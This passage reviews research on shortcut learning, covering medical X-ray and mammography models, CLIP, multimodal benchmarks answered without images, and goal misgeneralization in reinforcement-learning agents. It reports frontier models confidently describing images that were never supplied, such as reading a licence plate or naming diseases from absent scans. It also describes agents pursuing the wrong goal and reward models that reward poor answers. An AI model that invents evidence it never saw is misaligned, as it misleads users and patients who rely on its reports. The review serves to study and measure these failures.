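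Some shortcuts may still work in an external test. In both datasets, patient positioning differed in a similar way between positive and negative images, and networks could recognise a patient's sex. DeGrave and colleagues concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from signs of the disease. This is a reasonable inference, but they did not measure how much of the rest depended on each shortcut.

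These networks probably did little direct harm to patients. The Allen School (2021), the team's department at the University of Washington, reported that clinical use was probably rare or nonexistent, because doctors usually diagnosed COVID-19 with a laboratory test. Several hospitals had installed one of the models, COVID-Net, but it was unclear whether they used it for diagnosis or only for research.

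### Surgical ink and beer drinking

Shortcuts can also affect products already on the market. Winkler, Fink and colleagues (2019), in *Association Between Surgical Skin Markings in Dermoscopic Images and Diagnostic Performance*, tested a melanoma-detecting network approved as a medical device in Europe. They compared its results on images of 130 moles and melanomas with and without the violet ink surgeons use to mark skin. The ink raised the network's melanoma scores, and the share of harmless moles it classified correctly fell from 84% to 46%.

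Because the lesions were the same, different patients or labels can't explain the change. The network had probably learned to associate purple lines with suspicious moles, since doctors tend to mark those. Another possibility is that the lines affected its output because they were rare in the training images.

In 2024, Hill, Koback and Schilling trained networks to predict whether people avoided beer or refried beans, using more than 25,000 knee X-rays, according to Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*. ZME Science reports scores of 73% for beer and 63% for beans. The researchers did not think either habit shows in the knee.

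The networks may have used clues about where and when the X-rays were taken. In *Algorithmic shortcutting in medical image analysis*, Koback, Hill and colleagues (2024) found that a network could identify the clinical centre that took a knee X-ray with over 95% accuracy, and eating habits may differ between the centres' regions. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the networks could even learn the year an X-ray was taken. Real anatomy may also have helped, since men and women have different knees and may drink different amounts of beer. Above-chance accuracy on a medical image alone therefore doesn't show that the image contains a direct sign of the thing predicted.

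### Four public chest X-ray collections

Larger public datasets have not solved the problem. Rafferty and Rajan (2025), in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, trained seven kinds of network on each of four widely used collections: CheXpert from Stanford, MIMIC-CXR from Boston, ChestX-ray14 from NIH, and PadChest from Spain. They used only images taken from the same direction and matched the labels for six categories, including pneumonia, an enlarged heart and "no finding". The table gives one network's (DenseNet161) average AUC over these categories.

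| Trained on | CheXpert test | MIMIC-CXR test | ChestX-ray14 test | PadChest test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert | 0.848 | 0.561 | 0.550 | 0.766 |
| MIMIC-CXR | 0.501 | 0.879 | 0.478 | 0.490 |
| ChestX-ray14 | 0.516 | 0.652 | 0.921 | 0.723 |
| PadChest | 0.646 | 0.578 | 0.814 | 0.944 |

Several of the external AUCs are no better than guessing, much worse than anything Zech and colleagues found. An enlarged heart is a large and fairly obvious feature, so a drop to chance suggests that something besides shortcuts contributed, perhaps a difference in how brightness and contrast were processed in each collection.

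The results also varied a lot between networks. Among those trained on CheXpert, the AUC on PadChest ranged from 0.543 to 0.880, and two networks did better there than on CheXpert. Rafferty and Rajan trained each network only once, so part of this variation may come from the random seed, which also affected how retinal models performed on a new camera. The small number of positive images for some conditions may also contribute. The PadChest subset had just 48 images with a pneumothorax, which leaves about five for testing, yet that condition counts for a sixth of the average.

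Many networks also flagged almost every image from outside collections, because the researchers chose the decision thresholds on the training collection and reused them unchanged. On MIMIC-CXR, one network trained on ChestX-ray14 had a sensitivity (the share of diseased cases it flagged) of 99.9%, but a specificity (the share of disease-free cases it cleared) of 0.1%. Its AUC was 0.664, so it could still rank patients somewhat better than chance. A new threshold could help such a model, as it would have helped the fake-news classifier, but it could not help a model with an AUC of 0.5, which is chance level.

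Rafferty and Rajan also trained a network to identify which collection an image came from. It was right for about 90% of CheXpert images and nearly all images from the other collections, compared with 25% for random guessing. This can't directly explain the drops in the table, because each diagnostic network trained on a single collection and so could not have benefited from recognising it. Its shortcuts would have to vary within that collection, such as the department or the presence of a chest tube. Recognising the source becomes useful for predicting disease when developers pool collections with different disease rates, as in the pneumonia study.

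Two radiologists then reviewed 120 images from MIMIC-CXR and 120 from CheXpert, split equally among the six categories. Individually, they agreed with 52% and 59% of the MIMIC-CXR labels and with 49% and 50% of the CheXpert labels. For pneumonia in CheXpert, they agreed with only 35% and 15%. Some errors occurred because the labelling program mishandled negation. For example, it labelled one image as pneumonia although the report stated that there was nothing to suggest pneumonia. For 64 of the 70 CheXpert images where at least one radiologist rejected the label, the written report supported the radiologist.

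Most of the images in the sample had disease labels, which were less reliable than "no finding", so these percentages don't estimate the share of wrong labels in the full collections. The radiologists also disagreed on about a fifth of the images. Label errors still make the AUCs hard to interpret, since a model can score well by reproducing the labelling program's mistakes. But these errors probably don't explain the poor transfer between MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, because the same program labelled both.

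### Adding cancers from other datasets

In *Dataset-Origin Signatures and Shortcut Learning in Screening Mammography AI*, Hajishafiezahramini, Hamilton and colleagues (2026) tested whether preparing all breast X-rays in the same way removes differences between datasets. Their main dataset came from the screening programme of Newfoundland and Labrador in Canada, where most women have normal results. They wanted to know whether detection would improve if they added abnormal cases from two other datasets, one of digital images from China and the other of scanned film from an older collection.

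The researchers cropped every image to the breast, removed text and markers, and rescaled the brightness the same way for every image. They used a network already trained on mammograms to turn each image into a list of numbers, and trained only a simple classifier on those numbers.

| Abnormal cases added to the Canadian training data | AUC on the Canadian test | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.737 | 66% |
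| Chinese digital images | 0.644 | 55% |
| Scanned film | 0.640 | 55% |
| Both | 0.620 | 53% |

With the same features, another simple classifier identified the source of 98.8% to 100% of the images in each dataset, so preparing the images in the same way had not removed the differences between sources. All the normal images came from Canada and all the added images were abnormal, so Hajishafiezahramini and colleagues suggest that the model learned to detect the source instead of the disease.

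One of their own results is hard to reconcile with this. They tested the models on sets where some of the abnormal images came from the outside datasets but all the normal ones were still Canadian. A model that relied on an image's source should have done extremely well, at least on the outside images, but the AUCs were only about 0.65.

The added cases may have made the model worse for reasons other than a shortcut. Many had more obvious abnormalities than screening usually finds. Each training batch also had a fixed number of abnormal images, so the outside cases presumably displaced many of the Canadian ones. The study is good evidence that pooling can make a screening model worse, but weaker evidence that a shortcut was the cause. The researchers also tested only one network and did not retrain its main layers.

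### Other causes of a drop

A model can do worse on new patients without using any shortcut. In Rafferty and Rajan's internal test on CheXpert, the AUC was 0.883 for patients aged 40 to 64 but 0.597 for those under 40. Patients under 40 made up 6% of PadChest and 32% of ChestX-ray14, so a difference in patients' ages alone could raise or lower average performance.

Accuracy can also fall within one institution. Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of retraining and data partitions on the generalizability*, tested a COVID-19 model on two sets of patients from the same institution. The AUC was 0.76 on the first set and 0.67 on the second, which included patients from almost a year later. Vaccination and new variants may have changed how the disease looked by then, although the two periods overlapped.

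Changing only the suspected clue, as with the ink and the swapped markers, gives better evidence of a shortcut than a drop in accuracy does. *RoentMod* describes a newer test of this kind, in which a program adds signs of one disease to normal chest X-rays. Existing models then gave higher scores for other diseases too, which suggests that they had learned which diseases tend to occur together. But some of these diseases look alike, so part of the increase could come from the models confusing them.

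Hiding parts of an image gives a partial-input baseline like the ones for sentence pairs. *Mask of Truth* used this method and found strong evidence that networks use irrelevant parts of chest X-rays. For glaucoma, it found no sign of a shortcut in the AUCs. A network could still be misled by a clue inside the relevant part of the eye, which covering the rest of the image would not expose.

### Models that worked outside their training data

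Some models have done well on outside patients. *Artificial Intelligence-Based Detection of Pneumonia in Chest Radiographs* tested a commercial product on 948 emergency patients with shortness of breath. The product had an AUC of 0.923, a sensitivity of 95.4% and a specificity of 66%. When Zech and colleagues set their pooled network to a similar sensitivity in Indiana, its specificity was 23%.

The two tests differed in ways that probably favoured the product. In the product's test, two radiologists examined every image to decide the correct answer, so the result didn't depend on a program that reads reports. All the patients had the same complaint and came through emergency departments, which made the department less useful as a clue. The product's reported results also imply that about 59% of the patients had signs of pneumonia, so about 80% of its alarms were correct. With the same error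 rates and a pneumonia rate of 1%, as in Indiana, only about 3% of its alarms would be correct.

A model may also keep part of its performance at another hospital. *Simplifying Knee OA Prognosis* trained a model to predict worsening arthritis from the same knee X-ray collection as the beer study. The model's AUC fell from 0.808 to 0.709 on 274 cases from an outside hospital. What a model learns can therefore remain useful elsewhere, even when its training images also contain clues to meaningless traits.

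Careful data collection seems to reduce shortcuts. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* checked four COVID-19 datasets for differences in sharpness and contrast between positive and negative images. It found such differences in COVIDx, an early public dataset assembled by computer scientists, but not in the three datasets curated by medical professionals. It checked only for these differences, so the other three datasets may contain other shortcuts.

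The strongest evidence that such software can be useful comes from MASAI, a Swedish trial of breast screening. Lång and colleagues published its first results, covering about 80,000 women, in 2023. For half of the women, software scored the risk of cancer in each mammogram, and one or two radiologists then read it, depending on the score. For the other half, two radiologists read every mammogram without the software. Screening with the software found 244 cancers, compared with 203 without it, and required 44% fewer readings by radiologists.

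The trial randomly assigned women within the same screening programme, so differences in scanners or disease rates between hospitals could not favour either group. It included the many normal results that the Chinese and scanned-film datasets lack, and it counted confirmed cancers instead of labels extracted from reports. Radiologists still made the decisions and could overrule a misleading score. The trial therefore compared two ways of running a screening programme, and it can't show how accurate the software would be without radiologists or whether the software relies on a clue that happens to hold in Sweden.

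## Do large models trained on web data still exploit flaws in datasets?

Most of the models discussed so far learned from one fairly narrow collection, such as X-rays from one or two hospitals. Models trained on hundreds of millions of web images and pages should have less trouble, because such a wide collection will include some cows on beaches and some camels on grass. A model that identifies the animal by the ground will therefore make more mistakes in training. But web data also have regularities, and a more capable model can find subtler ones. The evidence is mixed. Larger models rely less on backgrounds, but large models can also answer many questions about pictures without seeing them.

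### Wider data and the robustness of CLIP

The best early evidence for improvement came from CLIP, a network that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions. To classify a photograph, CLIP compares it with a phrase for each category, such as "a photo of a flamingo", and picks the closest match. CLIP loses about 6 percentage points of accuracy on the new ImageNet test images that Recht and colleagues collected, compared with about 12 for typical ImageNet models.

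CLIP differed from earlier models in several ways at once. In *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)*, Fang, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) tested five possible causes of its robustness: the number of training images, their source, the captions, the phrases used for testing, and the loss function. They measured robustness by how far a model lay above the line relating ImageNet models' accuracy on the old and new test sets.

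"Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)" tested whether learning from captions makes models more robust. The study recovered the original Flickr text for 463,622 ImageNet images, then trained one network to match the images with their text and another to predict the usual category labels. For a given accuracy on ImageNet, both networks had roughly the same accuracy on test sets drawn from different distributions, so the captions added no robustness.

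Fang and colleagues then tried to reproduce CLIP's robustness with almost no language. They trained a network on 15 million Flickr images without their captions, then taught it categories by searching the captions for category names. It scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted tests, compared with 37.9% and 19.9% for a CLIP model trained on the same collection. Changing the test phrases or the loss made little difference, and earlier work had shown that adding images from the same source doesn't raise a model's accuracy on shifted tests beyond what its ImageNet accuracy predicts. They concluded that CLIP was robust because its training images were more diverse.

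The experiments show that the source of the images matters, but they did not vary diversity on its own. CLIP was also not trained on the ImageNet training set, so its ImageNet score did not benefit from training on data collected the same way as the test set. This may partly explain why its score drops less.

### Animals on unusual backgrounds

The tests that made CLIP look robust were mostly designed around the mistakes of ImageNet models, but *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024) introduced one based on CLIP's own mistakes, called CounterAnimal. The researchers took animal photographs from the nature website iNaturalist, labelled the backgrounds by hand, and ran one CLIP model on them. For each animal, they kept the backgrounds on which the model did best and worst, if its scores on the two differed by more than five points. CounterAnimal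 has 13,100 photographs of 45 kinds of animal.

The CLIP model used for the selection recognised 97.6% of polar bears on snow but 70.9% on grass, and 87.8% of vultures in the sky but 41.8% in trees. Its overall accuracy fell from 67.1% on the easy backgrounds to 37.0% on the hard ones. Using the same model for the selection exaggerates that drop, but 20 other CLIP models not used for the selection also lost 9 to 24 points.

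Wang and colleagues report that ImageNet models were more robust on this test. The difference is small between models that do about equally well on the easy backgrounds:

| Model | Easy backgrounds | Hard backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP, ViT-B/16 (LAION-2B) | 73.2% | 53.2% |
| ImageNet, VGG-11 | 73.4% | 56.1% |
| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (LAION-2B) | 82.2% | 66.3% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-101 | 81.8% | 68.2% |
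| CLIP, ViT-L/14 (DataComp) | 89.3% | 79.9% |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 89.1% | 81.5% |

The comparison also favours the ImageNet models, because Wang and colleagues picked backgrounds that were hard for a CLIP model. A test built around an ImageNet model's mistakes might give the opposite result. CounterAnimal is therefore good evidence that CLIP has its own weaknesses, but not that it has more of them than ImageNet models do.

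Some of these weaknesses may not come from the background. A vulture in a tree may be harder to see than one in the sky, and the ImageNet models also lost 8 to 20 points. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (2025) found that a method that focuses on the object left the gap almost unchanged for some CLIP models, at about 6 or 10 points, so the background can't be the only cause for those models.

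Larger networks did better on CounterAnimal. Among CLIP models trained on the same two billion images, the drop in accuracy shrank from 24.2 points for the smallest network to 10.6 for the largest. Adding more data of the same kind helped much less. Going from 400 million images to two billion reduced the drop by only 0.9 points for one network and 1.6 for another, as one would expect if the extra images mostly repeat the same links between animals and places. Filtering the data helped more. The larger of these two networks lost 16.0 points after training on the two billion images, but only 9.4 after training on DataComp's more strictly filtered collection.

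CLIP also makes mistakes that have little to do with scenery. *From What to How* (2025) found that CLIP was more robust to misleading visual cues than linear classifiers, but did much worse when category names were ambiguous, such as "crane" for a bird or a machine, and when the image contained writing.

### Umbrellas in the sunshine

Newer models answer free-form questions about pictures, so nobody can list the possible shortcuts in advance. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse*, Yang, Lee and colleagues (2025) instead searched a model's errors for ones caused by a familiar association, such as answering that the weather is rainy because someone is holding an umbrella in the sunshine. GPT-4o answered 55,911 multiple-choice questions about images and got 11,225 wrong. From these errors, GPT-4o proposed 1,717 candidates, and human reviewers accepted 194.

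For each of these, an image generator made ten pictures with the misleading cue and ten without it, all with the same right answer. The researchers kept the 124 cases in which at least one of three models was at least 30 points less accurate on the pictures with the cue.

The 15 models tested, all from 2025 or earlier, included GPT-4o, o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash. They answered 15 to 38% of the 124 original questions correctly, compared with 41% for guessing. On ordinary questions from the same sources, they scored 64 to 85%. Some of that gap is to be expected, because GPT-4o had already answered all 124 questions wrong and models often make the same mistakes. The generated pictures with the cue are a fairer test, and the models scored 23 to 51% on them.

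The 30-point filter is loose, though. A model that was right half the time with or without the cue would pass it by chance about 13% of the time. If three such models answered independently, at least one would pass about a third of the time, so some of the 124 cues may not be real.

Yang and colleagues also fine-tuned two open models on generated pictures with misleading cues, then tested them on cues they had not seen. Llama 3.2 11B's accuracy rose from 41.6% to 80.0% on the original questions but fell from 73.4% to 56.8% on ordinary ones. The researchers suggest that the models learned to attend to the whole scene, and that part of their earlier accuracy on ordinary questions had depended on shortcuts. A simpler explanation is that the tempting answer was wrong in every training question, so the models learned to avoid tempting answers, which would also raise the first score and lower the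 second.

### Answering without the question

Text benchmarks also have flaws. In a multiple-choice test, the options alone should not reveal the answer. Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024), in *Artifacts or Abduction*, removed the questions from three well-known benchmarks and gave only the options to four open models: LLaMA-2 70B, Falcon 40B, Mixtral 8x7B and Phi-2. In 11 of the 12 model-benchmark combinations, the models clearly beat a baseline that always picks the most common answer. LLaMA-2 did best, scoring 58.5% on HellaSwag, a test of predicting how everyday situations continue.

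They tested three explanations. The first was that the models had memorised the answers. To check this, they gave the models each question with four identical or blank options, so that only a remembered letter could help. The models did no better than the baseline, except in one case, where the margin was small.

The second was that some options look right in isolation. On two of the benchmarks, models did worse when given each option separately than when given all four together. The models must therefore have been comparing the options, for instance by detecting that one number is even and the other three are odd.

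The third was that the models could work out the missing question. When asked to write the question and then answer it, they did about as well as with the options alone. In 43 cases LLaMA-2 wrote a question that one of the options answered and used it to reach the right answer. Of those questions, 42% had the same meaning as the original. Some of the models' success therefore came from reasoning, which is hard to call a shortcut.

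Training on the options reveals much more. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to pick the right option without the question, then tested it on held-out items:

| Benchmark | Guessing | Options only |
|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA v2 | 50% | 83% |
| GoldenSwag | 25% | 93% |
| MMLU | 25% | 39% |
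| MMLU-Pro | 10% | 41% |
| SuperGPQA | 10% | 34% |
| MMMU-Pro (questions about images) | 10% | 51% |

Other researchers made GoldenSwag, a cleaned version of HellaSwag, partly because models could answer so many HellaSwag items from the options alone. Models without fine-tuning do worse on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the fine-tuned model did better on it than the 87% it scored on HellaSwag. Removing the clues that one method finds in a benchmark can therefore leave many that another method can find.

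Machine-written options seem to make the problem worse. MMLU-Pro used GPT-4 Turbo to add wrong options to MMLU questions, raising the total per question from four to ten. The fine-tuned model's advantage over guessing grew from 14 points to 31. HellaSwag also mixes human-written right answers with model-written wrong ones, so a difference in style can give the answer away.

As with other partial-input baselines, high scores from the options alone don't show that models use these clues when they also see the question. Without fine-tuning, Qwen3-4B scored only 23% on MMLU-Pro when given the options without the question.

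### Answering without the image

In *Mirage*, Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues at Stanford (2026) ran a similar test with images. They tested Gemini 3 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 on six benchmarks, three covering general images and video and three covering radiology, microscopy and medical cases. They ran each benchmark normally and then again with the images or video frames removed. The prompt still told the model to answer from the image.

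The four models kept an average of 70 to 80% of their accuracy without the images. This ranged from 60% to 99% across individual benchmarks, with medical benchmarks at the high end.

These percentages include correct guesses. On a yes/no test, a model that scores 70% with images and 50% by tossing a coin has "kept" 71% of its accuracy without using any clue. The radiology benchmark consists of yes/no questions, which may explain part of its high figure. For three of the models and three of the benchmarks, the study gives enough detail to correct for guessing, at 20% for the first two benchmarks and 25% for MMMU-Pro:

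| Benchmark and model | With images | Without images | Share of advantage over guessing kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA, GPT-5.1 | 61.5% | 43.8% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 63.5% | 44.9% | 57% |
| MicroVQA, Gemini 3 Pro | 68.8% | 32.1% | 25% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, GPT-5.1 | 65.5% | 43.9% | 52% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.9% | 49.2% | 64% |
| MedXpertQA-MM, Gemini 3 Pro | 77.8% | 37.9% | 31% |
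| MMMU-Pro, GPT-5.1 | 76.0% | 47.9% | 45% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.0% | 49.6% | 57% |
| MMMU-Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 81.0% | 44.6% | 35% |

All nine scores without images are well above guessing, even on MMMU-Pro, whose makers had already filtered out questions that text-only models could answer. But Gemini 3 Pro, the best of the three with images, depended on them much more than the other two did. The study reports that accuracy without images always exceeded what the images added, but for Gemini 3 Pro the images added more on MicroVQA and MedXpertQA-MM. The table's figures come from a later step of the study, which may have used different runs.

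The models rarely mentioned that the image was missing. Asadi and colleagues call a confident description of an absent image a mirage. They asked models 200 questions about images they never supplied, and the models responded with mirages more than 60% of the time on average. Gemini 3 Pro, for example, claimed to read a Texas licence plate and to count exactly 98 people in a crowd. When asked for diagnoses from absent scans, it named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined to diagnose. A model's written explanation that refers to an image is therefore poor evidence that the model used it.

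### A text-only model that beat radiologists

The four large models might have drawn on anything in their training data. For a more controlled test, Asadi and colleagues fine-tuned a text-only model with three billion parameters (adjustable numbers) on 100,000 questions from the public training set of ReXVQA, a large benchmark of multiple-choice questions about chest X-rays. Without access to any X-rays, the model beat all the frontier models in the comparison on the held-out test set and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average.

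The base model came out about nine months before the benchmark, so it is unlikely to have seen the test questions. Whatever it knew about this benchmark in particular came from the training questions. Those questions must have contained patterns linking the wording to the right answer that also held in the test set. Keeping the test questions secret prevents a model from memorising their answers, but the model can still learn how the benchmark's makers tend to phrase a right answer, because the training and test questions came from the same process.

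We can't conclude much from this result about how radiologists compare with machines at reading X-rays, because the radiologists had not studied 100,000 questions from the same source. The frontier models had not been fine-tuned on those questions for this test either. The result shows that a model can score high on this benchmark without reading X-rays, but not that the frontier models got their scores that way.

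### Clues, knowledge, luck and leaks

A model can correctly answer a question about a missing image for at least four reasons. The wording may contain a clue, general or medical knowledge may be enough to infer the answer, the answer may be right by chance, or the question may have been in the training data. Only the first is a shortcut in the usual sense.

*Watch Before You Answer* (Zhang, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from questions about videos. If the question is how a cookie changes after someone decorates it, the word "decorated" points to the option "It becomes more colorful". If the question is what a person relies on while descending a cliff, most people would say a rope. The second answer comes from knowledge that also works outside the dataset. So does an answer to a medical question based on the patient's age and symptoms, which a doctor would use too. Such questions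 are poor tests of vision, but a model that answers them from knowledge has not necessarily learned anything false, though it can still be wrong in unusual cases.

The image-free scores in *Mirage* combine all four. Subtracting the guessing rate removes luck on average. Leaks are harder to rule out for the large models. Naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini 3 Pro's image-free accuracy on two of the benchmarks, which suggests that the model had learned about those datasets, perhaps from leaked test questions or other published examples.

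Asadi and colleagues also told GPT-5.1 that the image was missing and asked for its best guess. Its accuracy fell on all three benchmarks they tried. Medical knowledge and luck should have helped as much as before, so the researchers suspect that the model uses hidden patterns only when it proceeds as if the image were there. But the instruction could also have changed its reasoning in other ways, and the researchers acknowledge that they have not identified the mechanism.

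### Removing the questions that need no image

To compare models on vision alone, Asadi and colleagues removed every question that GPT-5.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro or Gemini 3 Pro had answered correctly without the image. This left 23% of MicroVQA, 26% of MedXpertQA-MM and 25% of MMMU-Pro. They then tested the models on the remaining questions with the images:

| Benchmark | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 3 Pro |
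|---|---|---|---|
| MicroVQA | 61.5% → 15.4% | 63.5% → 22.1% | 68.8% → 23.2% |
| MedXpertQA-MM | 65.5% → 41.1% | 65.9% → 39.1% | 77.8% → 52.3% |
| MMMU-Pro | 76.0% → 67.1% | 68.0% → 68.2% | 81.0% → 72.8% |

The procedure also removes questions that models guess correctly by luck, so the three-quarters it removes are not necessarily all flawed. If three models guess independently, at least one is right 49% of the time with five options and 58% of the time with four. A benchmark with no clues would therefore still lose about half its questions.

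The lower scores are also hard to interpret. The procedure keeps only questions that every model got wrong without the image, so a model whose answers don't change when it sees the image scores zero. This may be why scores on MicroVQA are near or below chance. The procedure is also more likely to keep questions with faulty answer keys. Asadi and colleagues say that the cleaned scores are useful only for comparing the models used in the cleaning. They stress that they are not claiming that models never use images or that every high score is invalid.

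Gemini 3 Pro stayed first on all three benchmarks, and the only ranking changes were swaps between second and third place on two of them. The cleaned versions of these two have only about 430 and 510 questions, so differences of one or two points could easily be due to chance.

In a larger audit, *MMGist*, Yuan, Ruan and colleagues (2026) found that rankings hardly change. They examined 23,250 questions from 18 image benchmarks. Five smaller models, including GPT-5-Mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, answered each question without the image, eight times each to reduce the effect of luck. The researchers removed questions with average accuracy above 50%, or above 80% for yes/no questions, which took out 40.7% of the total. They also removed questions that were too easy or faulty, which left 7,262.

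Scores fell by 20.3% on average, but the new ranking of 27 models had a correlation of 0.98 with the original. The models ranged from about two billion parameters to Gemini 3.1 Pro, and differences in ability that large show up even when scores are noisy. Two models with similar scores could still swap ranks, as in *Mirage*. The flawed benchmarks seem good enough for choosing between a weak model and a strong one, but they are much less reliable as a measure of any model's visual ability.

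### Questions about videos

Newer models have become better at answering questions about videos without watching them. Zhang and colleagues gave several models only the questions and options from three video benchmarks:

| Model | VideoMME | VideoMMMU | MMVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 9.8% | 19.8% |
| GPT-4o | 47.0% | 38.6% | 46.6% |
| GPT-5 | 48.2% | 41.0% | 57.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 53.3% | 52.7% | 60.6% |
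| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 58.2% | 61.1% | 63.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 51.3% | 52.7% | 61.0% |

VideoMME was filtered to exclude questions that a leading model of the time could answer from the text alone, but that filter weakens as models improve. Some of the progress on these benchmarks therefore reflects better use of text. Zhang and colleagues found that the extra accuracy from watching the video often stayed flat or fell between model sizes or versions. Much of the improvement in text-only answers may come from legitimate knowledge, the largest category on VideoMMMU and MMVU.

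Training data contains the same kind of question. GPT-5-mini could answer 30.9% of a popular set of 263,071 training questions about videos and images from the text alone. Zhang and colleagues removed these questions and further trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, an open model, on the rest. Its average score on the three benchmarks was 4.6 to 6.2 points higher than that of a model trained on the full set, depending on the number of video frames. On questions that require the video, the gain was 3.5 to 5.0 points.

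These gains may be overstated, because the full-set model was Video-R1, an existing model whose makers had designed a supervised warm-up stage for it. A version of Qwen2.5-VL-7B with only supervised training also did badly, especially on MMVU. Training on the filtered data improved on the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B by 2.2 to 2.4 points, but some of that improvement may come from further training in general.

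The newest models named in these image and video studies, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and Qwen3.6, date from the first half of 2026. The results don't show whether models released in the autumn rely less on text.

### When the image matters but the object does not

Tests of whether models notice missing evidence can contain shortcuts too. In *From Knowing to Abstaining*, He and Chen (2026) examined benchmarks that mix answerable and unanswerable questions about images. On one benchmark, a simple classifier given only the text told the two kinds apart 90% of the time. Another benchmark blanked out table cells to make questions unanswerable, and a classifier given only the image identified these questions more than 99% of the time.

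For a new benchmark, He and Chen filtered out such clues and then tested eight open and three closed models. When simply asked the questions, the open models declined to answer only 11.4% of the unanswerable ones on average, and the closed models 16.3%. When asked directly whether a question was answerable, the open models recognised 78.0% of the unanswerable ones and the closed models 94.9%, although they also wrongly rejected many answerable ones. Most of the failures to decline therefore did not happen because the models missed the lack of evidence.

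A test that removes the whole image can also miss a shortcut within it. In *Seeing without Looking*, Lan, Sun and colleagues (2026) asked seven open models, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, yes/no questions about whether an object appears in a picture. Without the picture, all seven scored close to chance, so by this test they depended on vision.

The researchers then blacked out only the object in pictures that contained it. On the main benchmark, the models had answered "yes" for 93 to 99% of these pictures before the change, and still did for 67 to 94% afterward. The outline of a blacked-out object may reveal what it was. Blacking out a whole rectangle around the object lowered the range to 44 to 84%. When an image editor replaced the object with an unrelated one, the six models tested still answered "yes" 27 to 63% of the time. The rest of the scene was often enough for the models to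 report an object that was no longer there.

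## Does the same failure affect systems trained by reward?

In reinforcement learning, a program called an agent tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to more reward. When the task is to write good answers, the reward often comes from a reward model, a network that developers train on pairs of answers to give a higher score to the one a person preferred.

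Agents trained by reward and reward models can both learn shortcuts. An agent can learn the wrong goal even when the reward is correct, and a reward model can learn the wrong reward from people's choices, which can then mislead the system trained with it.

### The coin at the end of the level

CoinRun is a simple platform game introduced in *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to a coin at the far right, the only source of reward. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues trained an agent on 100,000 computer-generated levels of this kind. Because the coin was always at the right-hand end, "get the coin" and "go right" earned the same reward. Testing the agent on new levels from the same generator couldn't show which goal it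 had learned, because the coin was at the right-hand end in those levels too.

When the researchers moved the coin to a random place, the agent still dodged the obstacles, but it generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. They call this goal misgeneralization, in which an agent remains competent in a new situation but acts as if it had a different goal from the one it was trained on.

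The share of coins collected doesn't show this failure clearly. In a later rerun, *CoinRun* (2023), the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, compared with 55.50% for a baseline agent. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, so it probably got most of its coins in passing. However, Langosco and colleagues found that their agent missed the coin less often than a policy that treats the coin as invisible, so their agent may not have ignored the coin entirely.

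Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels made the failure much rarer, and more random placements helped further. Yet an agent that ignored the coin would have lost very little reward in those 2%. If it hit 55% of the moved coins by accident, it would miss the coin in only 0.9% of all levels. A test with the same mix of levels would hardly distinguish it from an agent that goes for the coin. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) showed, in theory and in small grid-world games, that training for the highest average reward can leave an agent with the wrong goal.

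How much variety an agent needs in training depends on the game. In a replication, *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost 20% of the level learned to collect them wherever they were. In a maze game, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching cheese near the top right corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until they varied the cheese's position over quite a large region.

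### More than one wrong goal

To test whether the CoinRun agent was heading for the wall at the end of the level or simply going right, Langosco and colleagues made the wall passable. An agent heading for the wall should have stopped there or come back, but this one continued through it in all 114 cases. The agent's critic, the component that estimates how much reward is still to come, had learned a different shortcut. Its estimates were highest just before the wall, whether or not a coin was visible.

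In another maze, the reward in training was a yellow diagonal line. When the researchers then offered the agent a yellow gem and a red line, it chose the gem 89% of the time. Nothing in training determined whether colour or shape was the goal, so whether this counts as a failure depends on what the designers wanted. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) calls a training environment ambiguous between two goals if the same behaviour is optimal for both throughout training. It proves that training in such an environment may produce an agent with the wrong goal, but not that it must.

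The failure can occur even when the two goals don't match perfectly. In a third game, the agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and each chest took one key. Training had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting keys was a good strategy. When there were twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless.

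In all these games the reward was correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) distinguishes goal misgeneralization from goal misspecification, in which the goal developers set is an imperfect stand-in for what they want. A reward model that has learned a shortcut is an example of misspecification, because a language model trained with it can get a high reward for poor answers.

### Longer answers

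In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) studied three collections of paired answers. In WebGPT, people compared answers to general questions. In Stack, the preferred answer to a technical question was the one with more upvotes. In RLCD, a language model wrote both answers, with instructions to make one worse. The researchers trained a reward model on each collection, then used it to train a language model with seven billion parameters. Lengths in the table are in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

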